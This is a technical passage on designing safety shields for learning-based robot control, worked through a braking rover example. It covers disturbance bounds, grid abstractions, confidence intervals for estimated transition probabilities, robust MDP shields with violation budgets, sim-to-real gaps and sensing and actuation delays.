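Another way to reduce the computation is to analyse a simpler model and let D cover what it omits. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2019) based its Hamilton–Jacobi analysis on a point mass, which has no tilt or rotor dynamics. A physical quadrotor learned a controller under the resulting safety filter without crashing.

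### The rover's robust margin

The rover's shield needs room for three things: one more forward step, braking at the weakest measured deceleration, and the largest sensor error. At 1.0 m/s it therefore allows "forward" only if the measured distance is at least

0.1 + 1.0² / (2 × 1.6) + 0.03 = 0.4425 m.

A reading of 0.4425 m means a true distance of at least 0.4125 m. The forward step leaves at least 0.3125 m, which is exactly the distance the rover needs to stop when braking at 1.6 m/s².

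Mitsch and colleagues proved general versions of these corrections with their theorem prover. One theorem multiplies the braking power by a factor of at most 1, and a factor of 0.8 reduces the rover's nominal 2.0 m/s² to 1.6 m/s². Another adds the position error to the required distance. A third handles errors in the measured speed by using the highest speed consistent with the reading. If the rover's speedometer could be wrong by 0.05 m/s, a reading of 1.0 m/s would have to count as 1.05 m/s, and the threshold would rise to about 0.48 m.

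The nominal threshold was 0.35 m, so the shield blocks actions unnecessarily over a 0.0925 m range whenever the rover brakes at 2.0 m/s² and the sensor reads correctly.

Outside D, avoiding a collision depends on luck. On the damp floor, where the rover brakes at 1.5 m/s², it needs 0.33 m to stop. If the sensor is accurate, a forward step from 0.4425 m leaves 0.3425 m, and the unused sensor allowance prevents a collision. If the sensor reads 0.03 m too far, the rover hits the wall at 0.25 m/s.

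### What a grid adds

To play the safety game on a computer, an engineer usually divides continuous states into cells. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that builds shields this way. In the paper, an action leads from one cell to another if some state in the first can move to some state in the second. A cell is safe if it has an action whose possible next cells are all safe. The paper states a theorem that a shield for the cells is also a shield for the original system.

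The theorem holds only if the list of next cells is complete, so the algorithm has to add every cell that the disturbed motion can reach. In the nominal model, a rover that brakes from exactly 1.0 m/s slows to 0.80 m/s within 0.1 s. With D included, it slows to between 0.78 and 0.84 m/s. If the speed cells are 0.04 m/s wide, the nominal model gives one next cell and D gives three. If the algorithm left out the fastest of the three, the shield would underestimate the remaining braking distance.

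A complete list is hard to compute, and no algorithm can always compute one for the general systems that *Uppaal Coshy* accepts. The tool instead simulates the motion from evenly spaced points in each cell and records where the simulations end. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss rare behaviour. They let the user repeat the random simulations and test the finished shield statistically, which gives weaker support than the theorem. For some nonlinear systems with disturbances, an engineer can avoid sampling by using the method in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015), which computes abstractions whose controllers provably satisfy their specification.

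Even a complete list makes the shield more conservative, because the game records only which cell the robot is in and has to use the worst position within it. At the nominal 2.0 m/s², the rover's five braking steps cover 0.09, 0.07, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 m, a total of 0.25 m. Suppose the distance cells are 0.1 m wide and the speed is known exactly. Any movement from the near edge of a cell takes the rover into the next cell, and the game then treats it as being at the near edge of that cell too. Each of the five steps therefore counts as a full cell, so the calculated braking distance is 0.5 m. It falls to 0.35 m with cells 0.05 m wide, and to the exact 0.25 m with cells 0.01 m wide, because each step then covers a whole number of cells.

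A longer sampling period makes the rover travel further before the shield can intervene, but a shorter one adds braking steps, each with its own rounding. With a period of 0.05 s and cells still 0.1 m wide, the rover brakes in ten steps and loses a cell to rounding in each, which doubles the calculated braking distance to 1.0 m. An engineer who shortens the period should therefore also make the cells smaller.

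Finer grids soon require too much computation. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) notes this problem and proposes changing the coordinates before dividing the state space. In extreme cases, according to the paper, no grid works in the original coordinates but a simple one works in the new ones. For the nominal rover, a good coordinate would be s − v²/4, the distance left after a full stop. This value does not change during braking, so the rover stays in the same cell and the rounding errors do not add up.

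### Choosing the shape of D

The simplest D is a single range that applies everywhere. It takes little computation and is safe if it contains the worst condition the robot will meet, but the shield must then account for that condition in every state. If part of the rover's floor has the three-degree slope described earlier, the global bound becomes 1.1 m/s², and the threshold at 1.0 m/s rises to 0.58 m even on the level part. A single bound can also rule out every state, as in the earlier pendulum experiment.

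A state-dependent set D(x) limits the extra margin to the places that need it. The rover would keep its threshold of 0.4425 m wherever its whole stopping path is level. Herbert and colleagues' equation allows such a set without modification, and the solver only has to use a different range at each grid point. Most of the extra work is testing, because each region needs its own measurements and a bound based on few tests is poorly supported. The shield also needs the rover's position, and if that is uncertain, it must use the worst bound among all the places where the rover might be.

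A correlated parameter set excludes combinations of values that cannot occur together. Suppose the rover can also accelerate at up to 2.0 m/s², and the floor's grip multiplies both acceleration and braking by a factor between 0.8 and 1. Mitsch and colleagues let this factor change between control periods, so their proof covers a robot that accelerates on good ground and then brakes on slippery ground. At 1.0 m/s, their formula requires 0.56 m of clearance before any sensor allowance. If the grip stays the same throughout, the lowest grip limits both braking and acceleration to 1.6 m/s², and 0.53 m is enough.

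The 0.03 m reduction is safe only if the grip stays constant during the manoeuvre, which it would not on a floor with a damp patch. To compute the smaller threshold, the engineer repeats the calculation for each grip value and keeps the largest result. This works for the rover because braking is the right fallback at every value. The calculation is harder for a robot whose best action depends on the unknown parameter, because the controller needs one action that works for all the values still possible.

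### When no safe action remains

Enlarging D can shrink the robust winning region but never expand it. For the rover, the region shrinks gradually at first. If D included braking as weak as 0.1 m/s², stopping from 1.0 m/s would take 5 m. In a room 4 m long, the shield would never allow that speed, but it would still allow 0.5 m/s wherever the rover had the 1.25 m it needs to brake. If D also included slopes steeper than about 9.4 degrees, gravity would overcome even braking of 1.6 m/s². A stationary rover could then slide into the wall, so no state would be safe.

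*On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) studies this breaking point for linear systems. If any Cₖ is empty, all later sets are empty too, and no controller can keep the system within its limits forever. In the drone example, a gust of up to α metres in either direction spreads the possible next positions over 2α metres. The zone is 1 m wide, so C₁ is empty once α exceeds 0.5. For more complicated linear systems, Trodden and colleagues derive formulas for disturbance sizes that are certainly too large, though smaller disturbances may also be too large. The critical size depends mainly on how fast the system diverges by itself if it is unstable, while the shapes of the state and input limits matter more if it is stable.

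If the winning region is empty, the shield has no basis for choosing one action over another. The earlier sets can still be useful, since a state in C₅₀ guarantees five seconds of safety at the rover's control period, which may be enough for someone to intervene. For a longer guarantee, the engineer has to find out why the region is empty. If the grid is too coarse, smaller cells may be enough. If D is wider than the robot's real errors, further measurements may justify a narrower one. If the disturbances are that large, the robot needs stronger brakes, a lower speed limit or a smaller operating area. The engineer can also switch to a probabilistic shield, which requires estimates of how likely each outcome is.

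### Worst-case bounds and disturbance budgets

Yu and Fan (2026) argue in *LEAP-CBF* that worst-case bounds describe strong but brief disturbances poorly. A bound on d at each instant also permits a disturbance that stays at the bound forever. Suppose the rover may cross a patch of oil and lose all grip for up to 0.1 s. D must then include a deceleration of zero, and because D doesn't limit how long that deceleration lasts, no stopping distance is long enough. But losing grip for a total of 0.1 s adds at most 0.1 m to the nominal braking distance of 0.25 m.

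The least-effort adversarial potential (LEAP) method therefore limits the disturbance's total effort, which is the integral over time of a chosen cost, such as the size of d. Its value J(x) is the smallest total effort that would make the system fail from state x while a fixed fallback policy is in control. The engineer sets a budget B, and the simplest version of the filter lets the main policy act while J(x) is above B and otherwise switches to the fallback.

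To prove this, suppose the system starts with J at least B and later fails. J is zero at failure, so there must be a last moment at which it equals B. After that moment only the fallback acts, and causing a failure takes a further effort of at least B. The total effort must therefore reach the budget, so the system cannot fail while the total stays below it.

On the rover, effort can be measured as the shortfall from 2.0 m/s² multiplied by its duration. Losing all grip for 0.1 s uses 0.2 m/s. If the rover always brakes at 1.6 m/s², a single stop from 1.0 m/s takes 0.625 s and uses even more, 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.25 m/s. The budget covers the whole run, so even a smaller steady error would eventually exhaust it. Cumulative budgets therefore suit short shocks, while constant errors in friction or mass are better handled by a bound that applies at each instant. An engineer could combine the two by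 setting the model's braking to 1.6 m/s² and keeping the budget for brief losses of grip.

So and colleagues approximate J with neural networks, training an adversary to cause failures with little effort and a fallback policy to increase the effort required. They have not proved that the training converges to the true J, so the theorem does not automatically cover the filter they deployed. In one simulated test, a robot with a top speed of 0.6 m/s had to cross a crowd of five agents moving at 0.9 m/s, with 200 runs per setting. Robots using filters trained against bounded worst-case disturbances collided too often when the bound was small and made too little progress when it was large. LEAP offered a better trade-off between collisions and completed crossings than these filters did at any bound tested.

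In the hardware test, a dog-sized, four-legged Unitree Go2 robot walked through four waypoints while avoiding a small Crazyflie drone. The filters had been trained with a drone that flew straight at constant speed, but the drone in the test turned towards the Go2 at random moments. The team compared safety rates and the distance left to the final waypoint after 30 s. LEAP did best, followed by the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs filter trained against bounded disturbances. In one encounter where the drone turned into the robot's path, the robot collided when using a Hamilton–Jacobi filter trained without disturbances but avoided the collision when using LEAP. The paper plots the hardware results, but its text doesn't give the number of trials or the rates, so the ranking is weak evidence of how large LEAP's advantage is.

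One reason to design for the worst case is that a single violation can be catastrophic, as Oh and colleagues stress. They treat D as part of the robot's operating conditions, the stated limits within which its guarantee must hold. A bound on each instant is also easier to check than a budget, because every braking test yields a deceleration to compare with the bound, while checking a budget requires knowing how disturbances add up over a whole run.

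They also trace much of the conservatism to approximations. Many filters add an allowance that overestimates the effect of the worst disturbance, so they protect only part of the largest robust safe set. On a simulated pendulum, their learned filter recovered nearly all of that set, and all 20 test runs that started near its edge stayed safe.

In a simulated Go2 test with forces of up to 50 N, the same type of filter kept the robot safe in all 50 trials. A filter that switched abruptly to a fallback policy kept it safe in 38% of trials, and the unfiltered walking policy did so in 16%. The first filter had an advantage because it predicted the forces with the same trained disturbance policy that produced them in the test. These results do not resolve the objection about brief shocks, because even the largest set that is safe against D can be too small if D allows a peak disturbance to last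 forever.

Tests on physical robots provide some evidence that training against worst cases helps. In *Gameplay Filters*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) tested a filter on a Spirit 40, another four-legged robot. The filter simulates each proposed action, followed by the fallback policy, against an adversary trained to make the robot fall, and allows the action only if the simulated robot reaches a stable stance. While someone pulled the robot with a rope, it crossed flat ground safely in 7 of 10 runs with this filter, 4 with a filter that relied on a learned safety value, and none with the unfiltered policy. On bumpy ground that was not in the simulator, the corresponding results were 10, 5 and 5 safe runs out of 10.

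Nguyen and colleagues also measured how strong a pull different policies could withstand. The policy trained against the adversary withstood at least 100 N in all four pulling directions. A policy trained with domain randomization withstood no more than 57 N in three of them. They explain that random disturbances rarely include the worst case, and are less likely to include it as the number of disturbance variables grows.

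Other hardware results are closer to demonstrations. A Go2 running a policy from *MAGICS* (2024) stayed upright through 25 seconds of tugging that peaked above 120 N. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) shows a Go2 with a safety filter jumping a gap and landing safely, but its tests against worst-case forces of up to 30 N were in simulation.

A filter trained against an adversary can still fail under some disturbances in D. Nguyen and colleagues trained a new adversary in simulation to defeat their finished filter, and only 3% of runs stayed safe, compared with 84% to 89% under random disturbances. The new adversary evidently produced disturbances that the original one had not.

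Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac address this problem on an autonomous car in *ISAACS* by treating the learned fallback as untrusted. Their filter computes a set that contains every position the car could reach while following the fallback under bounded disturbances, and rejects the proposed action if that set touches an obstacle. The guarantee therefore depends on the reachable set and the disturbance bound, not on how well the adversary was trained. Computing these sets can take too long for systems with many state variables, such as legged robots, so Nguyen and colleagues simulate a single trained adversary instead.

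## Building a shield from estimated transition probabilities

When a worst-case shield leaves too few safe actions, engineers can use a probabilistic shield instead. This requires an MDP with a probability for every transition, which is a combination of a state, an action and a next state. Engineers usually estimate these probabilities by counting outcomes in a simulator or in the robot's logs.

Suppose the rover can reach its destination over a narrow ramp, where it might fall, or by a longer route on level ground. The limit on the risk of falling is 1%. The point estimate of this risk is the number of falls divided by the number of crossings. If the true risk is 2%, the rover has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of completing 50 test crossings without a fall. In that case the point estimate is zero, and the shield allows the rover to use the ramp even though the risk is twice the limit.

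The problem grows with the number of actions, because the shield selects actions with a low estimated risk. If there are ten such ramps and the rover crosses each one 50 times, there is about a 99% chance that it will have no falls on at least one of them. The shield would allow that ramp, although it is as dangerous as the others.

### Clopper–Pearson intervals

An interval of plausible probabilities is safer than a single estimate. The Clopper–Pearson method finds the values of the unknown probability p that are compatible with the data. Suppose the rover falls k times in n crossings, and the engineer accepts a chance τ that the interval misses the true value. The upper limit is the largest p for which the probability of k or fewer falls is at least τ/2, and the lower limit is the smallest p for which the probability of k or more falls is at least τ/2.

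With no falls, the lower limit is zero, and the upper limit solves (1 − p)ⁿ = τ/2, which gives

p = 1 − (τ/2)^(1/n).

For 1,000 crossings and τ = 0.05, the upper limit is about 0.0037.

The shield's guarantee holds only if the intervals for all of the MDP's transitions are right at once. By the union bound, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of the individual chances. To keep the total at 5% across 10,000 transitions, the engineer gives each one τ = 0.000005. The upper limit for the ramp then rises from 0.0037 to about 0.0128, and the shield blocks the ramp even though the rover never fell in 1,000 crossings. Getting back to 0.0037 would take about 3,500 crossings in total, all without a fall. The number of crossings needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/τ, so making τ 10,000 times smaller requires about 3.5 times as many.

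*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) compares the Clopper–Pearson interval with Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler formula used in most earlier work on learned MDPs. Hoeffding's inequality extends the interval by √(ln(2/τ)/(2n)) on either side of the point estimate, however rare the event is. For the 1,000 crossings with τ = 0.05, its upper limit is 0.043, almost 12 times the Clopper–Pearson limit. In the paper's comparison, Clopper–Pearson gave narrower intervals for probabilities near 0 or 1, where a shield most needs precision. The paper also divides the error allowance among fewer transitions. If an action has only two outcomes, one interval determines the other, and probabilities that cannot affect the rule need no interval. Together, these improvements reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of up to 100.

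The engineer must fix the number of trials in advance. Collecting more trials whenever the intervals are too wide to build the shield gives the intervals more chances to miss the true value, and stopping at the first acceptable result makes it more likely that the shield is built from an interval that misses. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found this mistake in the correctness proofs of most earlier methods of this kind. They instead use confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every sample size simultaneously.

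### The robust Bellman operator

An interval MDP gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value. A robust MDP is more general and gives each state and action a set of possible distributions over next states. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build a shield for robust MDPs by treating the unknown probabilities as a game in which the policy chooses an action and an opponent chooses the most harmful distribution from the set.

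Let β(s) be an upper bound on the risk of breaking the rule from state s. The robust Bellman operator B computes a new value for each state from the values of the states that can follow it:

(Bβ)(s) = 1 if the rule is already broken in s, and otherwise

(Bβ)(s) = min over a of max over μ in P(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) β(s′).

Here P(s, a) is the set of possible distributions for action a in state s, μ is one of them, and the sum runs over the next states s′. If the rule depends on past events, s also includes the state of the safety automaton.

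Suppose the ramp has three outcomes. The rover crosses with a probability between 0.92 and 0.96, gets stuck near the edge with a probability between 0.03 and 0.08, or falls with a probability of at most 0.02. Getting stuck carries a further risk of 0.2, and a completed crossing carries none. The opponent starts from the three lower limits, which add up to 0.95, and has 0.05 left to distribute. It adds 0.02 to falling, the maximum allowed, and the remaining 0.03 to getting stuck. The worst-case risk is therefore 0.02 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.032. The probability of getting stuck cannot reach its upper limit of 0.08 because the probabilities must add up to 1. With point estimates of 0.94, 0.055 and 0.005, the risk would be only 0.016.

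The shield can use any β that the operator does not increase in any state. Every state then has an action that keeps the average value of β at the next step no higher than its current value, whatever the opponent does. If the policy always chooses such actions, the average value of β never rises. Since β equals 1 once the rule is broken, the probability of ever breaking it is at most the value of β in the starting state.

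The opponent chooses the transition probabilities separately for every state and action. For the rover, it can choose the worst combination of grips, such as poor grip on the ramp and good grip on the floor beside it, even if the same rubber wheels determine both. This makes the shield more cautious than necessary, like the disturbance bounds that ignored correlations. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues accept this because finding the best policy is NP-hard in general when the choices depend on each other, which means that no known algorithm solves all such problems quickly.

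### The violation budget

A shield that checks each action separately can let the total risk exceed its threshold, as in the earlier example of four steps that each offer a harmless action and another that fails with probability 0.1. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prevent this with a violation budget, the amount of risk the policy may still take.

The budget starts at p, the risk the rule allows. At each step, the policy chooses an action and assigns a budget to every state that could come next. Each state's budget must be at least its β, since the policy could not stay within a smaller one. The average of the new budgets under the worst distribution in the set must not exceed the current budget.

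In the four-step example, the budget starts at 0.1. A failed state needs a budget of 1, so after the risky action the budget v for the surviving state must satisfy 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × v ≤ 0.1. This leaves v = 0, and the shield blocks the risky action in the other three steps. If the estimate only places the failure probability between 0.05 and 0.12, the shield uses 0.12. The policy may then choose the risky action with a probability of at most 0.1/0.12, or about 83%.

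The violation budget also avoids the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues, because the policy sets a budget for each possible outcome before the outcome is known. In their example of two equally likely places, each with a fatal action, the policy can assign a budget of 1 to one place and 0 to the other, which averages to the tolerated 0.5, and then take the fatal action only in the place with a budget of 1.

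A policy now has to choose budgets as well as actions, which makes training harder. In their implementation, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore replace this choice with a fixed rule that raises the budgets of all possible next states by the same amount above β. In the example with two places, each would get 0.5, so the policy could take the fatal action with probability at most 0.5 in either place. The implemented shield is still safe, but it no longer admits every safe policy.

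### Soundness and optimality

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield is sound, meaning that any policy that follows it breaks the rule with probability at most p, whichever distributions the opponent picks. They also prove that if β is the exact worst-case risk, the shield is optimal, meaning that for every policy that is safe against the opponent, some policy that follows the shield earns at least as much reward. If β is only an upper bound, the possible loss of reward grows with the error in β. Optimality also requires that the shield's simplified model not merge histories that the full model distinguishes.

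Both properties concern the robust MDP. The shield is also safe for the true MDP if every interval contains the true probability, because the true MDP is then one of the opponent's options. The shield still blocks policies that are safe under the true probabilities but unsafe under the worst ones in the intervals. This over-blocking decreases as more data narrow the intervals.

The two probabilities in the guarantee, the confidence and the tolerated risk, have different meanings. Suppose the confidence is 95% and the rule tolerates a 5% risk. Then at least 95% of the data sets the engineer could have collected lead to a shield that keeps the risk at or below 5%. For the other data sets, the theorem gives no bound on the risk, and the engineer cannot tell from the data which kind they collected.

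### Transitions that never appear in the data

No number of successful crossings proves that the rover cannot fall. After 1,000 of them, the interval for the probability of a fall still extends from 0 to 0.0037. If the true value were 0.0037, the chance of at least one fall in the next 1,000 crossings would be 97.5%. For rules without a time limit, even a tiny probability matters. Kueffner and colleagues give the example of tossing a coin until it shows heads. The chance of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads is possible and 0 if it is not, and no finite run of tails can distinguish the two cases.

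One solution is to assume that the engineer knows which transitions are possible in the MDP (its graph) but not how likely they are. If the ramp has side rails that the rover cannot climb, the engineer can omit the transition for falling off the ramp.

The other approach is to assume that every transition that exists has a probability of at least p_min. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add up the lower limits on the probabilities of all the next states observed after an action. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, any unobserved next state would have a probability below p_min, so the shield can treat the list as complete. With p_min = 0.01, the sum exceeds this threshold after 368 crossings without a fall if τ = 0.05, and after 1,284 if τ = 0.000005.

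The engineer cannot confirm p_min from the data. If the rover actually falls in 0.2% of crossings, it still has a 48% chance of completing 368 crossings without a fall, after which the shield would treat falling as impossible. A known graph can also lack a transition that occurs in reality. If the engineer copies the graph from a simulator in which wheels never slip sideways, it will contain no transition for sliding off the ramp.

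### Tests of the robust shield

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield in three simulated environments, each with two variants. In the first, the agent filled a data buffer while limiting its use of a fast connection. In the second, it crossed a 15-by-15 grid containing bombs, and one move in ten slipped in an unintended direction. The third was a small Pacman maze with a ghost. The researchers took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair and set the overall confidence to 95%.

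The team compared four shields: one used the true probabilities, one used point estimates, and two used intervals, with either a known graph or a known p_min. At small and moderate sample sizes, the shields based on point estimates often missed the required safety level, for example in Pacman, although the policies often earned high rewards. Both interval shields met the required level wherever the team could build them. Their policies earned less with few samples and approached the reward achieved under the true-probability shield as the samples increased. In the variant of Pacman with slippery moves, the smallest samples left intervals so wide that no policy met the rule in the worst case, so the team could not build an interval shield.

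Each experiment was repeated with three random seeds and used 15 episodes per evaluation, too few to confirm that the violation probability stays below the 5% allowed in the standard Pacman maze. Even with no violations, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit at 95% confidence is 22% for 15 episodes and about 8% for the 45 episodes across all three seeds. The tests do show that point estimates can fail in practice, but the evidence that the interval shields stay below 5% comes mainly from the proof.

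Collecting enough samples on a physical robot would also take a long time. The bomb grid has 225 cells and five actions, so taking 20,000 samples of each combination requires 22.5 million samples. At 0.1 s per sample, a robot would need 26 days of continuous operation, not counting the time to return to each starting state. A simulator can easily provide that many samples, and the method assumes access to one.

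### Building a shield from existing logs

In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) use only recordings made by an earlier policy. They assume the transition graph is known, use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate an interval for each transition probability, and use the union bound to divide the allowed error probability among the transitions. The shield computes the worst-case probability that the robot enters an unsafe state before reaching its target, and allows an action if that probability is below a threshold.

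This shield ignores risks that the policy has already taken, unlike the shield with a violation budget. Galesloot and colleagues accept this to keep the computation manageable. The guarantee therefore applies to each action separately, and the total risk can exceed the threshold, as in the four-step example. If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows the least risky action and any others with nearly as low a risk.

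The earlier policy may also have tried some actions thousands of times and others never. An action without data gets such wide intervals that the shield usually blocks it. The choice of statistical method matters most for actions with little data. Suppose the log contains 100 attempts at an action and no failures, and τ is 0.000005. The upper limit on the probability of failure is 0.25 with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.12 with Clopper–Pearson. At a threshold of 0.2, which the paper used in three of its four benchmarks, the shield would block the action using Hoeffding's inequality and allow it using Clopper–Pearson. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that tighter intervals are possible and say they chose Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity.

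They added the shield to two existing algorithms that learn an improved policy from logs, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. On small data sets, the shielded versions performed better on average, and the gains were generally larger in the worst 1% of runs. In a Pacman maze with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better on average than all unshielded runs did on average, at every data set size. In Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses slippery ice with holes, shielded policies trained on little data avoided the holes but did not reach the goal.

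The paper did not report violation rates. It inferred safety from rewards, since only unsafe states gave negative rewards. Because the threshold was fixed, a shield built from more data had narrower intervals and allowed more of the earlier policy's risky actions, so that policy performed worse in some benchmarks.

The main advantage of this approach for a physical robot is that the recordings can come from the robot itself, although Galesloot and colleagues used only simulated environments. Someone still has to run the earlier policy safely while recording. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to collecting all the data first. Their method instead updates the estimates and the shield while the agent acts.

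### Sampling error and simulator error

If the samples come from a simulator, the intervals bound the error from having a limited number of samples, but not the difference between the simulator's probabilities and the robot's.

Suppose the rover falls in 0.1% of simulated crossings and 1% of real ones. After 100 simulated crossings without a fall, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is 3.6%, so the interval happens to include the real value. After a million simulated crossings with 1,000 falls, the interval runs from about 0.094% to 0.106%. The extra simulation has narrowed the interval so much that it excludes the real rover's risk. A shield built on this interval would satisfy the theorem for the simulated rover but allow about ten times that risk on the real one.

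Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that the simulator follows the true MDP, so their proof does not cover this difference. Kim and colleagues warn more generally that a policy can still succeed at its task after the move to hardware while its safety mechanism intervenes too late.

The engineer can widen the set of distributions to allow for simulator error. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) uses all distributions within a given total variation distance of the simulator's. This distance is the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. With a distance of 0.01, the upper limit for a fall rises from 0.0037 to 0.0137. But the engineer needs evidence from the robot to justify the 0.01, and for rare events that takes many trials. Showing that the robot falls in less than 1% of crossings would again take 368 crossings without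 a fall.

Simulation can reduce the number of robot trials somewhat. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) pairs some robot tests with matching simulations and uses the average difference between their results to correct the mean of a much larger set of simulations. The resulting confidence interval is valid for the real robot, and it needed 20–25% fewer hardware trials than robot tests alone for similar precision. The method estimates a policy's average performance, not the individual transition probabilities that a shield needs, and it does not reduce the number of robot trials if the simulator predicts the real results poorly.

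Some papers with "sim-to-real" in their titles do not involve a physical robot. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the difference between a mathematical model and a simulator, using the robot simulators Gazebo and PyBullet. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) shows that its bound on the data needed to certify a policy as safe increases with the gap between simulation and reality, and that no amount of data can certify an unsafe policy. Its experiments used simulated benchmarks.

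Samples from the robot remove the simulator error, but they describe only the conditions in which the engineer collected them. Suppose the rover completes 1,000 real crossings without a fall, 50 of them on a damp ramp. The upper limit on the probability of a fall is 0.37% for the whole set. If dampness affects the risk, the shield needs a separate estimate for damp ramps, and the 50 damp crossings give an upper limit of 7.1%.

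## Allowing for delays in sensing, communication and actuation

The rover's shield has so far treated every sensor reading as current and every command as immediate. On a physical robot both arrive late, and a simulator may show almost none of this delay. *Catch Me If You Can* (2026) reports that a system for correcting a robot's movements with camera feedback took 2.04 ms per pass through the feedback loop in simulation and 71.01 ms on hardware. The neural network took 1.95 ms in both cases. The camera added 62 ms, and communication and actuation added the rest.

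### Measuring the delay from sensor to motion

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-VLA V2*, split the delay into parts that an engineer can measure without special equipment. The simplest is the time from an image's timestamp to its arrival at the computer. They compared the two clock readings and found that this took 33 ms on their robot arm. The timestamp is also late, because the camera assigns it after taking the picture. To measure this delay, they filmed a strip of LEDs that displayed the computer's clock and compared the time shown in the image with the image's timestamp, which was 55 ms later.

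For the arm, they commanded a steady sway and filmed it next to a screen showing the current time, the commanded position and the position the arm reported. The lag between two signals, as a fraction of the cycle, gives the delay. If the arm sways once every two seconds, for example, a lag of 27 degrees is a delay of 150 ms. They measured a delay of 150 ms between command and motion, and the arm reported its position another 50 ms later. The total from exposure to motion was 55 + 33 + 150 = 238 ms, excluding computing time.

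Delays differ widely between robots. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used a similar set-up on another robot and measured only 15.3 ms between command and motion. Adding the camera's delays and 61.6 ms for the neural network gives about 127 ms, not counting network transfer or time spent waiting in queues. With a control period of 0.1 s, a shield would have to round this up to two periods.

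Most of the 150 ms delay on Yang and colleagues' arm comes from its position controller, which follows a steadily moving target at a constant lag but settles gradually after a sudden stop. A single delay measured during smooth movement may therefore be a poor estimate for emergency braking. For the rover, the engineer should record real stops and note when the deceleration reaches its full value. Treating all the time before that moment as delay is cautious, because the rover already slows a little as the braking force builds up.

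The engineer also needs to know how much the delay varies. Wu and colleagues give a spread of 1.8 to 6.2 ms for each component but no maximum. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026), which covers a widely used robot software framework, describes measurements of the 95th-percentile delay. At ten control steps per second, the delay would exceed that value about once every two seconds. The survey also mentions experiments in which variable processor speeds lengthened the delay, so the engineer should test with the robot's full software running. A later delay may still exceed the longest one in the logs, just as a later stop may be weaker than the weakest of the rover's 99 stops.

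If the sensor and the controller run on different computers, their clocks may disagree. The engineer can avoid this problem by timing a message's round trip on one clock. *Performance Evaluation of ROS2-DDS middleware implementations facilitating Cooperative Driving in Autonomous Vehicle* (2024) subtracts the time the other computer spends processing the message and halves the remainder to estimate the one-way delay, which assumes that both directions take equally long. Halving is unnecessary if the shield needs only the total delay.

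### A correct decision that comes too late

Suppose the rover's total delay is 0.2 s, or two control periods. At 1.0 m/s, the shield built for weak brakes and sensor error allows "forward" when the measured distance is 0.4425 m. With the largest sensor error, the true distance at the time of the reading is 0.4125 m. The rover covers 0.2 m during the delay and 0.1 m during the forward step, so it starts braking with 0.1125 m left. Braking at 1.6 m/s², it hits the wall at 0.8 m/s. Even with an accurate sensor and the nominal braking of 2.0 m/s², it would hit at about 0.66 m/s.

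The shield therefore has to add the distance covered during the delay:

0.4425 + 0.2 = 0.6425 m.

A reading that is 0.2 s old has the same effect as a command that takes 0.2 s to act, because the rover starts braking at the same point in both cases. Most work on delay in shields assumes delayed observations, but *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025) studies delayed actions in continuous time.

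The 0.6425 m figure assumes that the rover keeps moving at full speed during the delay. If the shield has already sent two "brake" commands that the latest reading does not yet reflect, the rover will have slowed to at most 0.68 m/s by the time the next command takes effect. A forward step is then safe at a measured distance of about 0.41 m or more. To use this shorter distance, the shield has to store its recent commands.

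### The delayed safety game

In *Indecision and delays are the parents of failure*, Chen, Fränzle and colleagues (2020) analyse safety games in which the controller receives each state d steps late. The last observed state and the d actions chosen since then form the state of a new game without delay. The actions are stored in a queue, with the oldest removed and the newest added at each step.

Let A_d(s, [a₁, …, a_d]) be the set of actions that the shield allows after observing state s with the actions a₁ to a_d in the queue. With no delay, A₀ is the ordinary shield. The algorithm computes each set from the one for a shorter delay:

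A_d(s, [a₁, …, a_d]) = ⋂ A_{d−1}(s′, [a₂, …, a_d]).

The intersection runs over every state s′ that can follow s when the robot executes a₁. An action is therefore allowed only if it would be safe with the shorter delay no matter which of these states is observed next. If no action is allowed, the algorithm goes back and forbids the choice that led to this queue. It must also find safe actions for the first d steps, before any observation arrives.

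If the original game has |S| states and |A| actions, the new game for a delay of d steps has up to |S| × |A|^d states. This is up to four times as many states for the rover, which has two actions and a delay of two periods, and up to 15,625 times as many for a robot with 25 actions and a delay of three steps. Chen and colleagues reduce the work by solving the game for delays of 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the controller cannot stay safe when starting from a state with a short delay, it cannot do so with a longer one, so the algorithm removes that state before continuing.

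Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) used this algorithm to build "delay-resilient shields" in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*. Computation time still grows quickly with the delay. For a car with three actions approaching an intersection, it rose from 13 s for a delay of one step to 167 s for three.

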